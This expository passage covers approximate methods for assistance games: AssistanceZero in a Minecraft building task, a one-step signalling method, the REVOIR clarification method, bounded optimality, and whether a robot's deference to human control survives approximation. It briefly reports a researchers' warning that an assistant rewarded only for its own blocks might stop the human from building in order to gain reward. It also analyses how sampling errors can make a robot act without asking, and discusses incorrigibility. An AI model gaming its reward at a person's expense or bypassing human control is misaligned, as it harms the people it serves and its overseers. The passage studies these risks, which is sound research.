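Russell attributes the hierarchies in people's behaviour to their limited computational abilities. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³⁰¹ sequences of a thousand words, so nobody writes an essay by comparing them all. Instead, the writer commits to a subgoal, such as finishing the introduction, and can drop it if it turns out to be a bad idea.

The same approach works for the thirty-decision month. Suppose there is one decision a day and the assistant plans the month as five separate six-day blocks. Each block has 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the assistant checks 320 combinations instead of more than a billion.

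The plan is exact if no decision in one block affects the value of a decision in another. But the flight on the 3rd and the hotel on the 9th fall into different blocks, and each is worth nothing alone, so an assistant that plans the blocks separately may book neither. It can avoid this by planning all five blocks twice, once with the trip and once without it, which takes at most 640 combinations. Each further yes-or-no choice handled this way doubles the work, so subgoals save computation only if a few high-level choices capture most of the connections between blocks.

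A machine can plan with subgoals that differ from the person's. This may be efficient, but it can make the machine hard to work with. For example, an assistant might book the hotel before the person has decided on the trip, because that order suits its planning but not the person's.

### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero combines a short search, a value estimate, a fixed human model and a restricted set of goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human and the assistant build a house together, but only the human has the plan. The building space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Either player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This makes more than 20,000 actions, most of which are impossible at any given moment. The houses come from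 an earlier study in which people built whatever they liked. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

The researchers first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from rewards without planning ahead. PPO learned to build a house when it had the plan, but it failed as an assistant. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and each wrong block lowered its reward by a point, so it learned to place hardly any. The shared reward also depended on the human's actions, which made it hard to learn what the assistant's own actions had contributed.

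Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this "could be dangerous", because the assistant might then earn more reward by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them instead.

AssistanceZero learns to predict the house separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero always knows what a move leads to and who has won. An assistant knows neither the human's next action nor the reward, because both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero's network therefore takes in the whole history of the game and produces four outputs:

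- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- for every position, a probability for each block type in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human might take next

Before the assistant acts, the program runs a series of simulations. Each one goes as follows:

1. At the current history h, it picks the assistant action a with the highest Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the action's average result so far, π is its probability from the network, N(h) counts all the actions tried at h, and N(h, a) counts how often one of them was a. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly.
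2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted block types.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that the search has not visited before, where it uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
5. It updates the averages for all the actions along the way.

The program runs 100 simulations per action during training and favours the actions it has tried most often. The network then learns to reproduce the search's choices and to predict the rewards, the human's actions and the real house more accurately.

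With a simulated human that imitates recorded players, the results on houses not used in training were:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The search helped train the network, but switching it off after training made no measurable difference to how well the network acted.

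### Simulated builders and real ones

AssistanceZero needs a human model for training, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts real players' actions, so lower is better. The table shows four of the models building alone:

| Model of the human | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
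| Maximises reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Combines imitation with tree search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models build much faster than people and predict their actions poorly. The imitation model, trained on only 18 games by five players, predicts single actions best but builds too slowly because its small errors accumulate. Adding tree search to imitation brought its speed close to that of real players. When the researchers tested each assistant with all eight human models, the assistants trained with this combined model did best overall, and those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst.

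Using the combined model, the researchers compared AssistanceZero to two assistants trained more like current commercial ones. The first learned to predict what a builder would do next, as a code autocompletion tool does. The second also learned to imitate an expert human helper. These two assistants built 2 to 3 percent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26 percent and reduced the human's block actions from 245 to 179. The second assistant learned from only nine games of expert help, so it might have done better with more data. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that usually follows imitation in training language models, because it was hard to apply in this setting.

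They then recruited 16 people, each of whom built the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying orders. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert human's at 4.0. They also had to place or break significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The study is small, but it shows that the benefits were not limited to simulated humans.

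### Why so many goals were manageable

Specifying one of the 10⁴⁰⁰ goals takes about 1,330 bits, whereas specifying a ranking of all possible futures for the thirty-decision month takes 31 billion bits. AssistanceZero stores ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in total, instead of listing the goals.

These numbers are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block, because the reward counts each block separately. But they can't represent connections between positions. If a house is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the table is the same as if each block were independently wood or stone. The network partly compensates by recalculating the table after each action. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest.

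The task is also forgiving. An assistant can dig a foundation while it knows little about the house, and either player can remove a misplaced block. Planning someone's month would be harder if no one could undo an early mistake, such as missing a wedding.

A goal in this game describes far less than a whole future. It ranks structures by how many actions it would take to turn them into the planned house, so a missing door counts the same as a missing block at the back. It can't represent a person's wish to build the roof themselves, or a preference for no tower over an unfinished one. It also stays fixed, whereas people often change their minds about a house once they see it half built.

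Laidlaw and colleagues gave participants their goals by showing them the plan, so participants did not have to work out what they wanted, as in the knapsack experiment. AssistanceZero therefore shows that a machine can act well when it is uncertain which of a very large number of well-defined goals a person has. The experiment did not test whether a machine can help someone whose preferences are incomplete or whose answers depend on how the question is asked.

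### One round of reasoning about each other

The one-step method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac simplifies the reasoning between the players instead. Its assumption that everybody knows the goal after a single step is usually too optimistic. A robot that expects to learn everything by tomorrow has no reason to pay for information today. But in some games the assumption is correct, and the method can check whether it is:

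1. For each goal, it works out how a person would act alone.
2. For each human action, it works out what a simple robot would infer if it expected people to act alone, and how that robot would respond if it sometimes made mistakes.
3. For each goal, it finds the human actions that lead to the best result with this simple robot.
4. It checks that no action is best for two different goals, and that each of these actions still allows the best result the team could have achieved if the robot had known the goal all along.
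5. If both conditions hold, the real robot treats each action as a signal for its goal. Otherwise, the method reports that it does not apply.

In the block-building example, two blocks remain. The first shape needs both at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. The simple robot again gives the first shape a probability of 25 percent. If it makes mistakes at a moderate rate, the expected scores for the human's next block are:

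| Goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| First shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Second shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the first shape should therefore choose the side, and one who wants the second should choose the top. Neither signal takes an extra move, because each block belongs in the intended shape anyway. This calculation depends on the simple robot's occasional mistakes. If the robot always chose its best response, both actions would score 0 for the first shape and 2 for the second, so the method would find no signal.

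The final check takes a number of steps proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions. The method also requires solving an ordinary MDP for each goal to find the best plan with full information. This is much easier than solving a POMDP, but every goal needs its own action. In the Minecraft task, even if each action, chosen from 20,000, carried as much information as possible, a human would need more than 90 actions to single out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

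Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in calculations with two shapes, varying the robot's initial belief and how reliably the human chooses the better action. The human's reliability matters a lot. In the example above, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the first shape to only 40 percent if the human follows the Boltzmann model with an α of 1, and the robot still builds the second shape. The belief rises to 86 percent with an α of 5 and to 99 percent with an α of 10.

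The method can also do worse than a simpler one if people don't send signals. Suppose the human acts as if alone, so someone who wants the second shape chooses the side half of the time. A robot that treats the side as a signal for the first shape then builds the right shape 25 + 37.5 = 62.5 percent of the time. The simple robot always builds the second shape and is right 75 percent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. This helps someone who has learned the convention, but experiments would have to show how quickly people learn it.

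### How far language-model assistants are from this

Current assistants based on language models don't solve assistance games. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) write in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing methods for solving these games "cannot be applied" to goals and conversations in natural language. A program can't list everything a user might mean by a request and has no reliable probabilities for the possibilities.

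Their own method, REVOIR, uses a language model to fill these gaps. The model generates a few things the user might mean, typically five in one of the experiments, and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

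Suppose someone asks for a table on Friday, and an assistant estimates a 60 percent chance that they want a quiet restaurant and a 40 percent chance that they want a lively one. The right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so booking a quiet restaurant immediately has an expected value of 0.6. If asking first reduces the value by 0.1, it is worth 0.9. But if the user can correct a wrong booking and lose only 0.2, booking immediately is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the assistant should book without asking.

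Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions and on simulated household tasks, such as cooking for someone who wants non-dairy milk. In the household tasks, it satisfied only 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences, even when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

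Without such a method, language models rarely asked for clarification, and they generally asked less when they reasoned more. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as they had interpreted it. The tests used relatively small models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so larger ones may behave differently.

All the users were simulated too. Human judges agreed with 72 of 89 decisions by the simulated user to accept or reject an answer. REVOIR uses the reasoning of assistance games but lacks their guarantees, because it looks only one question ahead and its designers don't give a bound on how far its guesses about the user's intent can be from the truth.

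### The best program for a given machine

An approximation needs a standard besides its distance from the exact solution, which may be impossible to compute on any available machine. Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call a program bounded optimal if no other program on the same machine achieves higher expected utility in the same environment.

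This standard accounts for the time a program spends computing. Suppose one program finds the perfect restaurant in an hour, but there is a 50 percent chance that the table will be gone by then. Another takes a second and finds a restaurant that is 80 percent as good. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.8, so the faster program is better. On a machine a hundred times faster, the first program needs 36 seconds. If that reduces the chance of losing the table to 1 percent, its expected value rises to 0.99 and it becomes the better choice.

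Finding the best program can itself be difficult. Russell and Subramanian construct such programs for a restricted class of designs and also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well in sufficiently complex environments as the best program does on the original machine. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare running times.

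Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that an algorithm earns at least about 63 percent of the reward of the best pair of policies, however long that pair would take to find. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare programs directly in experiments. AssistanceZero beat the alternatives they tried, but a better program for the same hardware may exist.

Bounded optimality is a sensible standard for assistants, but applying it requires knowing the utility function. In the Minecraft task, the researchers could score every program because they had the house plans, but nobody has a comparable plan for how a person's month should go. Two programs might look equally good by every available measure even if one ignores something the person cares about.

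### Whether deference survives approximation

Russell's main argument for assistance games is that a machine uncertain about human preferences has a reason to accept human control. In the earlier example, acting was worth 1 and deferring about 2 for a robot that took its uncertainty into account. If the human is rational and deciding takes no time, effort or other resources, deferring never has a lower expected value than acting.

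This reasoning can tolerate some error. If that robot's estimates for acting and deferring are each off by less than 0.5, it still defers, because the true values differ by about 1. In general, the robot chooses correctly whenever the true difference is more than twice the largest possible error in either estimate, and the horizon formula gives a limit on that error. But when a robot is nearly certain, the difference between acting and deferring is small, so even a small error can change its decision.

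Sampling is more dangerous when the possible harm is rare. Suppose an action is worth 1 with 95 percent probability and −50 otherwise. Its expected value is −1.55, so the robot should not act without asking. If the robot represents its uncertainty with five random samples, there is a 77 percent chance that none of them includes the harmful case. It then calculates no benefit from asking, and even a tiny penalty for asking makes it act without doing so.

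Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking a question never lowers the expected value of the next action, provided that asking carries no penalty and the assistant can choose from the same actions before and after the answer. But this expected value is calculated from the assistant's beliefs. If its five guesses about the user all leave out the same danger, it could still conclude that a question would be pointless.

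A small family of rewards can cause the same problem permanently. Russell notes that one of the basic results, that the robot's help has non-negative value to humans, depends on assumptions about which preferences the robot's prior includes and how biased that prior is. If an action is good under every candidate reward, the robot will calculate no benefit from human control over that action, however careful the calculation.

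The robot's model of the human also matters, even when the list of goals is complete. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the simple robot in their example incorrigible in the short term if it initially gives the first shape a probability below one third, because the human then cannot get that shape. Their own robot starts with the same uncertainty and reward, but a human who knows its convention can get either shape.
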